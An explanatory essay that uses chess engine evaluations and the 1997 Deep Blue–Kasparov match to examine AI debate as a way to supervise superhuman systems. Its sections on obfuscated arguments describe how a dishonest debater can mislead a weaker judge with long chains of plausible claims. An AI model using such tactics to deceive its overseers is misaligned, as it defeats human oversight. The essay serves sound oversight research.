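# Chess engine evaluations as a test of how to judge superhuman intuition in AI debate

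## How chess engines judge positions, and why such judgments are hard to debate

A chess engine is a program that evaluates a position by giving a number for how well one side stands, and predicts the moves both players will make next. The strongest engines play far better than any human. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call them "silent experts" because they give no reasons for their evaluations. A player who disagrees with an engine has good reason to think the engine is right, but often can't find out why.

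People who work on supervising advanced AI systems expect this situation to arise outside chess too. A system may know more than its overseers, and part of its knowledge may be intuition, meaning judgment learned from many examples rather than derived by steps that anyone could quote. In one proposal for supervising such systems, called debate, two of them argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate depends on arguments, so it is difficult to handle correct judgments that have no argument behind them, which chess engines routinely produce.

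### From a position to a number

Chess has two players, White and Black, who move in turn. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the king cannot escape, and many games end in a draw. The pawn is the weakest piece, and a player who is several pawns ahead will usually win. A lot also depends on where the pieces stand, and the effect of their placement is hard to put into words.

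An engine starts from a static evaluation, its judgment of a position before it looks at any further moves. In older engines, such as the Deep Blue machine that beat the world champion in 1997, programmers wrote the rules for this judgment by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, instead used a neural network that learned only from games the program played against itself. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training shifts until the outputs fit the examples. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.

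Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. One of its networks, BT5, has 240 million parameters and, as Bhaskar and colleagues report, plays at a near-superhuman level without looking ahead. This is close to a pure case of intuition, because the network turns a position into a number without any intermediate step that has the form of a reason.

Stockfish, the other main engine here, has a network that evaluates a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish team trained it on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had already scored. Because Stockfish learned its intuitions partly from Leela, agreement between the two engines about a position is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who learned separately.

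The engine then searches possible continuations and uses the results to correct its initial evaluation. Suppose White has two moves, and positive numbers favour White. After the first move, Black can choose between replies that lead to static evaluations of +0.9 and −0.6, and after the second, between +0.3 and +0.2. Black would choose the lower number each time, so the first move is worth −0.6 and the second +0.2. White should therefore play the second move, and the original position is evaluated at +0.2. This is the minimax rule, which Stockfish applies repeatedly, searching one half-move deeper each time.

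There are too many possible moves to search them all deeply. The starting position has 20, later positions usually have more, and the Stockfish developers estimate that a complete search would stall at a depth of perhaps eight or ten half-moves. Their engine therefore drops most branches on quick evidence, shortens others and follows a few critical ones further. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per half-move. That comes to some 640 million positions, whereas a complete tree with 30 moves at every turn would hold around 10<sup>74</sup>. Because its search is selective, Stockfish can miss a short checkmate that a plain search would have found much sooner. Stockfish also relies on speed, and on the best hardware it searches more than 500 million positions a second.

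Leela and AlphaZero look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples one line of moves at a time from the current position. The search favours moves that the network rates as promising, that have scored well in earlier lines, or that it has seldom tried. At the end of each line, the network evaluates one new position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move in that line. After several hundred lines, the best moves have received most of the visits.

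A chess engine that judges positions better can play equally well with much less search. While setting up an experiment for *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) let Leela examine 400 positions per move (engine programmers call these nodes). They then looked for the number of nodes at which Stockfish would score about even against it in a match of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with its neural network, and about 4.1 million with the older evaluation that human experts had written. The exact ratio between Leela and Stockfish doesn't mean much, because the two engines search differently. The comparison between the two versions of Stockfish is more reliable, and there the older evaluation needed about fifty times as many nodes as the neural network.

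Stockfish is currently the strongest engine. It won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, played from January to April 2026, by 59 to 41 against a newcomer called Reckless, and this was its twelfth season title in a row, as Chessdom reported in *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela was the runner-up the season before. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which turns rating differences into expected match scores. Its strength relative to people is hard to measure because, as the Stockfish developers explain, that would require a human who could get at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

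### Centipawns and win probabilities

Engines traditionally report their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +100 centipawns, usually displayed as +1.00, used to mean that White's advantage was worth one extra pawn. The unit is easy to understand, but it makes a poor scale because equal steps can affect the result very differently. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that going from 0 to 1 leaves the weaker side with a position it can still hold, going from 1 to 2 usually loses it the game, and going from 10 to 11 changes nothing.

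Stockfish has since tied the number to results: +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. Its developers fitted the conversion to games the engine played against itself, at one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Leela adopted the convention in 2023, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) notes that +1.00 is still roughly what a centre pawn is worth at the start of the game. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead use the formula of the chess site Lichess, on which +0.75 to +1.25 corresponds to a win chance of 57% to 61%. Anyone comparing evaluations from different sources has to check which conversion each one uses.

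Leela's own scale avoids pawns altogether. For each move its search estimates *q*, the expected result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and *d*, the probability of a draw. The evaluation of the position is that of the best move. Since a draw counts as 0, two facts connect these numbers with the chances of winning and losing:

*q* = P(win) − P(loss)

P(win) + *d* + P(loss) = 1

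Adding the two lines removes P(loss), and what remains is

P(win) = (*q* + 1 − *d*) / 2

If *q* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.50, the chance of a win is (0.30 + 1 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.40. Draws take up another 50%, which leaves a 10% chance of a loss, and the difference between wins and losses is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, which matches *q*. If *q* stays at 0.30 but *d* falls to 0.10, the chances become 60% for a win, 10% for a draw and 30% for a loss. Both positions have the same expected result, but a player who needed to avoid defeat would prefer the first.

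The draw probability can show differences between positions that a single score does not. Leela Chess Zero's developers describe two drawn games from the final of an engine championship. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 on every move from move 22, while Leela put the probability of a draw below one half until move 50 and gave both sides real winning chances. In the other, Leela rated the game a dead draw from early on.

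The same post shows a line of Leela's output. After 184 nodes, it gives an evaluation of 33 centipawns, then 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand, then the moves d2d4 d7d5, in which each side pushes the pawn in front of its queen two squares. (The figures fit the formula, since *q* is 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, and half of 0.114 + 1 − 0.324 is 0.395.) The moves are the principal variation, the sequence of best play that the engine expects from both sides. The output offers nothing else to a person who wants to know why White has the better chances, and how far anyone can trust the principal variation is a separate question.

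### The evaluation and the true value

Chess is a finite game with no hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) that would follow if both sides played perfectly. For most positions, nobody knows this value. An evaluation of 0.30 expresses the engine's uncertainty about the result rather than a true value, and the engine's developers also let the figure depend on who is playing.

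The developers of Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish tie their engines' win, draw and loss probabilities to particular players. Since 2023, Leela has let users enter ratings for White and Black, and its probabilities for the same position change accordingly. Stockfish converts its evaluations into probabilities by assuming that two equal copies of Stockfish are playing. Its developers expect this conversion to change as engines improve, with an evaluation of 0.0 coming closer to a certain draw. Fluri and colleagues instead describe Leela's evaluation as a prediction of the result under optimal play, which is the natural way to read it when testing the engine.

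An engine's evaluation and the position's true value do coincide when the search finds a forced checkmate, because that proves the result. Leela reserves a *q* of exactly 1 or −1 for this case, according to Fluri and colleagues, whereas Stockfish reports a winning probability of 100% once the probability is high enough, so its 100% can be a very confident estimate rather than a proof.

This makes an evaluation hard to check. If an engine gives White 40% wins, 50% draws and 10% losses and Black then wins the game, the result does not show that the engine was wrong. A better test is to take many positions with the same forecast and check whether their results match it on average. But if the results come from games the engine played against itself, they may never reveal an error that both copies share. Nor can one tell from a good average which individual evaluations to believe.

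### What debate asks of the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Two systems defend rival answers, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. If honest answers are easier to defend than false ones, the systems learn to give honest answers, even though the judge could not have found them alone.

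Debate is attractive because the judge sees only a small part of the argument. A large claim rests on smaller claims, and those on smaller ones, down to steps that a person can check. The opponent picks the claim that looks weakest, the debate moves to that claim, and this repeats until it reaches a checkable step. If the argument splits in two at every level, 20 choices are enough to reach any one of about a million end points. If the opponent can steer to the faulty one, the judge never needs to read the rest. Formal results supported this hope for debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

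*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges. The researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick, but one trick still worked after all the changes. They imposed a fixed structure of claims and objections when debaters gave evasive answers. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers added cross-examination, which let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had gone since.

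### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano describe what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which a small number of steps are wrong. It is too long for anyone to find the errors by checking a few steps at random. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

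The problem with that reply is that a dishonest debater can make it just as well against a long argument that is sound. Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated chain of claims, one debater who vouches for it and another who says that it must contain an error somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one. If one of a thousand steps is false and the judge checks twenty at random, the chance of finding it is 2%.

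Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers chose because it is hard to factor. The debate is about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a standard mathematical test, which shows that it does, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, that it has none above X, and that it therefore has none. One of these claims is false. A debater who could reliably say which one, for every X, could find the factors, which nobody can do in reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool an attentive judge, because the two arguments look so different. They found the arguments in the physics cases much harder to tell apart.

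Making such an argument takes no special insight. The debater picks a claim related to the answer being defended, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, shows that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the argument probably contains several substantive false claims, from which almost anything follows. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so cross-examination can't reveal them.

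Barnes and Christiano work with the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation. The other, intuition, is learning from data and generalising, as when a doctor recognises an illness after seeing hundreds of cases. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. An honest debater with the second kind has to build an argument after the fact, and that argument may look nothing like how the debater came to know the answer.

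The honest debater would still be safe if the judge accepted that the opponent could easily have shown any flaw in the honest argument. The opponent's failure to show one would then count in the argument's favour. But the honest debater may know how easy flaws are to show only through what the report calls "an intuition based on seeing many examples", and a judge who has not seen the examples has no reason to accept it. Barnes and Christiano suspect that this problem is widespread, and that experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson, with the same confidence, in steps the layperson can verify.

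The researchers' evidence comes only from a modest number of debates between people on one kind of question. Their central claim is that they saw no way to tell the two sorts of argument apart, but they did not show that none exists. They present this as a possible limit on the size of the arguments that debate can handle. They name two ways forward: find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or find grounds to trust what a system has learned from its data without verifying it case by case. Work on chess engines is mostly relevant to the second.

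### Why chess makes a useful test

An engine's evaluation contains both of Barnes and Christiano's kinds of knowledge, and in chess we can see where one ends and the other begins. Search is step-by-step reasoning, and a judge who knows the rules can replay any line it produces. The static evaluation at the end of each line is learned from data. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White's advantage in a quiet position is real. One shows a line of good moves for White, the other improves on Black's play, and after fifteen moves they reach another quiet position, which the engine again rates in White's favour. The judge has followed every move but understands the new rating no better than the first.

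Chess suits this test because nobody disputes how a game ended. Fluri and colleagues note that people can easily tell whether an engine won but cannot assess its individual decisions. The rules are simple enough for an amateur to know for certain whether a line is legal or a king is in checkmate. Yet the game is large enough that an engine needs judgment and cannot rely on remembered games alone. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate of about 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions and notes that new ones often arise after only a few moves.

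Chess is also an easier test than many others. AlphaZero's network learned from millions of games with definite results, but many of the questions people would want to ask a superhuman system have no such result to learn from. A debater trained to win also has an incentive to mislead people, which a chess engine lacks. If people cannot judge unexplained evaluations in chess, they should therefore expect more trouble elsewhere, but success in chess would carry over less readily.

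A strong engine can easily check the moves of weaker players. Pleiss and colleagues grade the moves of language models by centipawn loss, the amount by which Stockfish's evaluation drops after the move. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss far above 100 means it was a blunder. This works because Stockfish is much stronger than the models it grades. No available engine is that much stronger than Stockfish, so a person who doubts one of Stockfish's evaluations has to find another way to check it.

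## Reading the engine's main line: Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

The simplest check on an engine's evaluation is to read its principal variation and see whether the moves make sense. Garry Kasparov couldn't do this in May 1997, when he was world champion and lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, by 3.5 points to 2.5. He saw only the moves it played. The second game troubled him most, and he suspected that people had helped to choose the machine's moves, so he asked for the program's logs. IBM published them in 2000, so we can compare what Kasparov believed with what Deep Blue had computed.

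Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). Team members Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success partly to search extensions, which follow selected lines beyond the normal depth, and partly to a complex evaluation function. Programmers and grandmasters had worked on that function by hand, so it was not intuition in Barnes and Christiano's sense. In principle, the team could look up every term behind an evaluation. But Hsu put the number of positional parameters at over 6,000 (Silver, 2014, *Komodo 8*). Nobody could follow a sum of that length as an argument, so Kasparov was no better placed than someone who faces a neural network today.

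### The quiet moves

In chess notation, 36.axb5 is White's 36th move and 36...axb5 is Black's. A capital letter stands for a piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight), and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. A small letter and a number name a square, x marks a capture, and + marks a check.

After 35 moves of game 2, material was level, but Deep Blue, playing White, had much more space. The Independent's chess column reported that everyone expected 36.Qb6. The queen would attack a bishop and help to win pawns, and Black would have to gamble on 36...Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. White would then be two pawns ahead, but Black's pawn would have left e5, allowing the black queen to move there with counterplay.

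Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4. The bishop occupied the square Black's pawn needed, so the counterplay never began. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger".

Schaeffer and Plaat give a less mysterious explanation. Deep Blue had first preferred 37.Qb6, but the move "failed low", meaning it turned out worse than the search had assumed. It still won material, but Black got a lot in return. After about fifteen minutes, instead of the usual three, the program settled on 37.Be4, which kept the gains without the drawbacks. The accounts disagree about when Deep Blue took so long. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, writing from inside Kasparov's camp in *A new era*, put the fifteen minutes at move 35. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*,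 found almost seven minutes for move 36 in the published logs.

Mader also gave the position before move 36 to two commercial programs, Fritz 9 for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47. He estimated that each examined more positions than Deep Blue had. Both still ranked 36.Qb6 first, but their evaluations of it fell during the search, from a peak of +2.00 to +1.04 in Fritz and from +1.39 to +0.52 in Shredder. Other engine analyses support Deep Blue's choices. In *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Dann Corbit posted an analysis of some 6.4 billion positions that gave 36.axb5 as the best move, with 37.Be4 to follow. Another user added Stockfish 14.1's evaluations for move 37, which were +2.28 for 37.Be4 and +0.64 for 37.Qb6. Kasparov was therefore right that the quiet move was very good, but the sense of danger he saw in it came, at least in part, from a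 long search.

### A resignation in a position that was probably drawn

Eight moves later, Deep Blue played 45.Ra6, attacking the black queen. Exchanging queens with 45...Qxc6 46.dxc6 would have left Black in a hopeless position, so Kasparov resigned. Within hours, analysts on the internet found that he could have played 45...Qe3.

The Independent's *Chess* gave the main line that week. White wins a bishop with 46.Qxd6, and Black moves the rook out of danger with 46...Re8. If White then saves the remaining bishop with 47.Bf3, Black draws by perpetual check, because the white king can't escape the queen's checks. One computer suggested 47.h4 instead, after which taking the bishop loses for Black. Further analysis found the reply 47...h5, whose only purpose is to make one more check possible many moves later. During game 3, C.J. Tan of the Deep Blue team told the audience that the team had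 given the machine 45...Qe3, and that after several minutes it had evaluated the position as a draw.

Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him he had missed a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes before he agreed.

Silver prints the log entry for 45.Ra6. At each of the last three search depths, the principal variation begins with 45...Qxc6, and the final evaluation is +1.62. Kasparov made the same mistake as Deep Blue by assuming that Black would exchange queens. Deep Blue's final line continues for thirteen half-moves after that exchange, but those moves are irrelevant if Black has a better 45th move.

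Later engine analysis mostly supports the draw. Silver tested Komodo 8 for ChessBase, which sells the engine. Komodo found 45...Qe3 within seconds and lowered White's advantage from about +2 to +0.40. Its line ends in a series of checks. In the thread with Corbit, one programmer recalled that at least two programs had reported a draw after running for almost a day. Uri Blass replied that those programs had wrongly scored the position as equal because material was level, and that White keeps an advantage with 47.Qc7+ Re7 48.Qc6.

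In 2017, two players took Black against Lyudmil Tsvetkov in exactly this line, with takebacks allowed, and both games were drawn. In the thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Tsvetkov still maintained that White wins in 90% of the variations. He challenged the others to prove the draw "with lines for each and every variation", of which he guessed there were some 100 billion. On another forum, a poster in *Did Kasparov resign too early vs Deep Blue?* argued instead that White has to show a win. The evidence fairly strongly favours a draw but does not prove it.

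### What the logs could settle

After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have made some of Deep Blue's moves. He said he knew how computers played and could not understand how a program that found 37.Be4 could then miss an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed the draw too. They attribute both the find and the miss to search depth, since the consequences of 37.Be4 lay within the program's search while the perpetual check lay a few half-moves beyond it. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich were also troubled by how differently Deep Blue had played in games 1 and 2, although they admit that they had no solid evidence.

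Kasparov asked for printouts of the program's calculations. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a newspaper report that survives in an unofficial copy, IBM agreed to leave the logs with a neutral party. The report also quotes Kasparov doubting that anyone could prove Deep Blue had made a particular move. Two weeks after the match, he wrote in *Time* that he still had not received the complete printouts.

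The logs IBM eventually released give the search depth, evaluation, principal variation and time for each move. They fit the programmers' account of the missed draw, because the entry for 45.Ra6 shows that the search never reached the draw. But the logs came from the company under suspicion, and Mader wondered why IBM had kept them for three years after taking the machine apart.

Other programs provided better evidence, because IBM had no control over them. One user in the thread with Corbit ran Rebel 8.0, a program for home computers released in 1996, and after an hour it chose 37.Be4. He had not worked out how long this would have taken on a computer of the time, and an old version of Fritz failed to find the move. Kasparov later apologised to the Deep Blue team in his book *Deep Thinking*, explaining that within five years of the match, commercial engines could reproduce all of Deep Blue's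 best moves. This answered the question of who had chosen the moves but did much less to explain why they were good.

### One line and a complete proof

According to Bhaskar and colleagues, a good chess explanation should contain a recommended move, a principal variation that supports the recommendation by showing what follows from the move, and prose that explains the reasoning.

The log for move 26 of the same game, which Silver also prints, shows how much one line can substantiate. Deep Blue surprised grandmasters by pushing a pawn with 26.f4, and its final evaluation was +0.46. The principal variation has ten half-moves: 26.f4 exf4 27.Bxf4 Rb8 28.Be3 Be7 29.axb5 axb5 30.Ba7 Rb7. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm that these moves are legal and leave the two sides with equal material. But Kasparov left the line at the first opportunity with 26...Nf6, and most of the predicted moves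 were never played.

To prove that White wins, one needs a good move for White in every position that can arise, and an answer to every reply that Black could choose. Suppose that each player has 30 legal moves at every turn and that the proof is ten half-moves long. White moves five times, and one move is enough each time. Black also moves five times, and the proof has to cover all 30 possibilities each time. The number of final positions is therefore

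1 × 30 × 1 × 30 × 1 × 30 × 1 × 30 × 1 × 30 = 30<sup>5</sup> = 24,300,000

The line contains 10 moves, while the proof contains about 26 million. A judge who looked at one final position per second would need more than nine months to check all 24.3 million of them. A complete tree, which also includes all of White's alternatives, would have 30<sup>10</sup> final positions, or about 590 trillion. The proof only works if White has clearly won in every final position, for example by checkmate. If the final positions only have good evaluations, the proof depends on 24.3 million evaluations instead of one.

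The same count applies to proving a draw, except that the defender is now the one who needs a single reply to every possible White move. Tsvetkov was therefore right about what a proof of the draw would require, but he had no such proof of a win for White either.

A refutation line is easier to provide, because it only has to show that an argument fails. Deep Blue's evaluation of +1.62 relied on a line in which Black exchanges queens. Once the judge sees that Black can play 45...Qe3 instead without losing at once, that line no longer supports the evaluation. The claim that Black then draws is separate, and the analysts took much longer to prove it.

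### "What if I play this instead?"

A judge who distrusts a line can stop at any move and propose another. The engine then searches from there and returns a new line with a new evaluation. This is a powerful way to question an engine, since the judge needs only the rules of chess to ask and the engine has to do the work. In 1997, asking about a single move was enough to turn Deep Blue's winning evaluation into a draw. (An automatic version of the question plays the engine's own recommended move and asks for a new evaluation.)

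It is hard for a judge to know which alternative moves to ask the engine about. Along a line of ten half-moves with 30 legal moves each, Black has 5 × 29 = 145 alternatives. A patient judge could try them all, but each answer would be another single line with alternatives of its own. Kasparov knew far more chess than almost any judge would, and he did not think of 45...Qe3. Debate has a clear advantage here over reading the engine's line alone, because the opponent would propose the alternative. An opponent of Komodo's strength would have found 45...Qe3 in seconds.

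The judge also runs out of questions when a line ends in another unexplained evaluation. The line after 26.f4 does, with level material and no attack under way. The grandmaster John Nunn, whom Silver quotes, gave the human reason that a position already under pressure often collapses when the opponent opens a second front. This is good general advice, but the judge cannot tell from it whether this position will collapse. Komodo 8 preferred the slower 26.Bd1, which it evaluated at +0.77, and one could find a principle to recommend that move too.

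### Why a novice believes some refutations

Tactical refutations are short, leave the other side little choice, and end in something a novice recognises, such as checkmate or the loss of a queen. A check often allows only two or three legal replies. If White gives five checks in a row and Black has two replies to each, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 final positions, and a novice with a board can go through all of them. If Black has only one legal reply each time, the line alone is a complete proof. But the novice has to look at the line, and in one experiment with advised players, someone ignored a refutation one move long.

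A positional refutation offers none of these advantages. In a debate about move 36, the dishonest side could recommend 36.Qb6 and show how White wins two pawns. Every move is legal, and the novice can count the pawns. The honest side would answer that Black's queen and pawns become too active, and show a line to demonstrate this. But White is still ahead in material for much of that line, so the material count, which is all the novice can measure, favors the wrong move. Fritz had to search for about forty minutes before its evaluation of 36.Qb6 fell from +2.00 to about +1, and even after 21 hours it still ranked the move first. To decide for the honest side, the novice would have to know how much Black's activity is worth in pawns, which is the judgment the two debaters were supposed to explain.

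## Playing the position out as a debate

When reading the engine's line doesn't settle a dispute, two strong players can continue the game from the disputed position, and the judge only has to recognise the result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduces its proposal with a similar example from Go. Suppose AlphaZero recommends a Go move. Only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge the move itself, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, and the two copies can play until the game is over. A novice can then count the score and see which side won.

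AlphaZero learned this way, with the rules of the game deciding the winner instead of a human judge, and became far stronger than any person. This gave Irving and colleagues some hope that debate could supervise superhuman systems on other questions. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game. The winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur couldn't evaluate any of the moves.

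### One game as evidence about all the others

Whether a move is best depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to show to a judge. Irving and colleagues claim that a single path through this tree is evidence about all of it if strong opponents choose the path. If Black had a better defence than the one in the game, a strong player would have chosen it. A principal variation also contains the best moves the engine could find for both sides, but the engine found them in one search. In a playout, the players search again at every move, so they can find replies that the first search missed.

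The proposal included one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other, the liar, to support a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it could switch digits during the debate. The pixels the opponents chose were therefore much more informative than random ones. The liar could not misreport a pixel, just as a chess player cannot misreport where the pieces stand, but a debater who argues in words can lie to the judge.

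### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem in complexity theory about debate between perfect players. Complexity theory studies how much time or memory a computer needs as questions get longer. The amount is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, and exponential if it grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. When *n* is 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> has 31 digits.

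In the theorem, the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. On its own, it can answer only easy questions. If a debater, Alice, may give it a statement *x* to check, it can also settle questions whose answer has a short proof. If a second debater, Bob, may then reply with a statement *y*, Alice wins the debate about a question *q* when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

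where 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A computer can search every line of a short game using little memory, even when there are exponentially many lines. It goes through them one after another and only has to remember the current line and the best results so far along it. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is therefore in PSPACE. A judge who knows only the rules could learn who should win by watching one perfectly played game.

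Other questions can be turned into games. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about the lower half or the upper half. Bob says which, Alice divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Bob can expose any wrong total if he always knows which half contains the error, but if he can't count the primes, he has to guess.

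### Chess on larger boards

Complexity theory describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, so researchers apply it to chess on an *n* × *n* board instead of the standard board. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in this generalised game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, and "complete" means that this question is as hard as any of them. Until then, researchers knew only that the problem was at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, according to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018). *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the generalised game as having one king per side and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. The proof needs no knights, and it applies to arbitrary positions, not to an enlarged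 version of the usual starting position.

EXPTIME contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe that it is larger. If they are right, there are chess positions on large boards that no debate of polynomial length could settle, even between perfect players, because the games can last exponentially many moves. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) notes that in the positions Fraenkel and Lichtenstein constructed, either White wins or Black forces a draw by repetition. A judge who stopped such a game early might be unable to tell a slow win from a draw.

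Ordinary chess prevents endless games by letting a player claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A game can contain at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves, so it lasts no more than 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves if someone claims the draw at the first opportunity. Irving and colleagues suggest another way to handle games that are too long for a debate. One debater may claim that, say, 100 moves are too few to settle the question. The two then play on, one trying to delay and the other trying to win quickly, and if nobody has won after 100 moves, the claim stands.

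### Players who make mistakes

No real engine plays perfectly, so the result of a playout between two particular players may differ from the position's true value. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

The players have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger player can win from an inferior position. Playing the position twice, with the players changing sides, reveals a difference in strength. A losing player also has reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues point out that in Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. The result may then depend on a fight that had little to do with the original dispute.

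Two copies of the same engine are equally strong, but they also have the same blind spots. Suppose IBM had tested Deep Blue's evaluation of +1.62 after 45.Ra6 by letting a second Deep Blue play Black. The first machine predicted that Black would exchange queens, and the second, running the same program, would probably have done so. White would then have won, and the game would have appeared to confirm an evaluation that was probably wrong. The game record would not have shown the move that both machines had missed.

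### How many games it takes

A single game between imperfect players can go either way, so the judge needs a number of them. Suppose one debater says that White's expected score is 55%, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the other says that it is 50%. Over *N* games, the average score has a standard error of σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the score in one game. Statisticians often require a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which would arise by chance only 5% of the time if the position were equal. The required number of games is then

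*N* = (1.96 × σ / 0.05)<sup>2</sup>

Without draws, σ is 0.5 for an even contest, so *N* = 19.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 384 games.

Draws reduce the number because they vary less from the average than wins and losses do. If White wins 25% of the games, draws 60% and loses 15%, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.55. The variance, which is σ<sup>2</sup>, is

0.25 × 1<sup>2</sup> + 0.60 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> + 0.15 × 0<sup>2</sup> − 0.55<sup>2</sup> = 0.0975

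and the formula gives about 150 games. Even these numbers are rather low. If White's expected score really is 55%, the match will still fall short of the threshold about half the time, and the judge would need twice as many games to detect the advantage four times out of five. Larger advantages are easier to detect. An expected score of 60% without draws takes only 96 games by the same formula.

The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. Two engines without any randomness could repeat the same game 384 times. Even with some randomness, many games may follow the same line for a long time and provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would. Playing more games also doesn't correct an error that both copies make. If neither copy ever considers the drawing move, White may win every game, and the judge will become more and more confident of a false claim.

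### A lead that disappears without a visible mistake

Suppose an engine evaluates a position at +1.00, and a debater claims on this basis that White wins with best play. The position is actually a draw, but nobody knows this. Two copies of the engine play it out. White's evaluation falls by 0.025 with each move and reaches zero after 40 moves, and the game ends in a draw. The claim was wrong, but nobody can identify a move as the error, because a move that loses only 2.5 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice by the standard of Pleiss and colleagues.

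The debater can still insist that White was winning and went wrong somewhere. If this were true, White would have had a win before one particular move and only a draw after it. But the evaluations might not drop suddenly at that move, and the judge could see exactly the same game whether or not the debater is right. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can easily say who won a game of Go but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game to look at.

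This resembles the obfuscated arguments of Barnes and Christiano, in which both debaters know that a long argument is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. But in their debates, the judge examines only the step at which the debate stops, and that step is usually correct. In chess, a draw counts against the claim even if Black can't find White's error or explain why the advantage was an illusion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives Go as an example of a task that is easy to supervise because a simple procedure can determine the winner from the final board.

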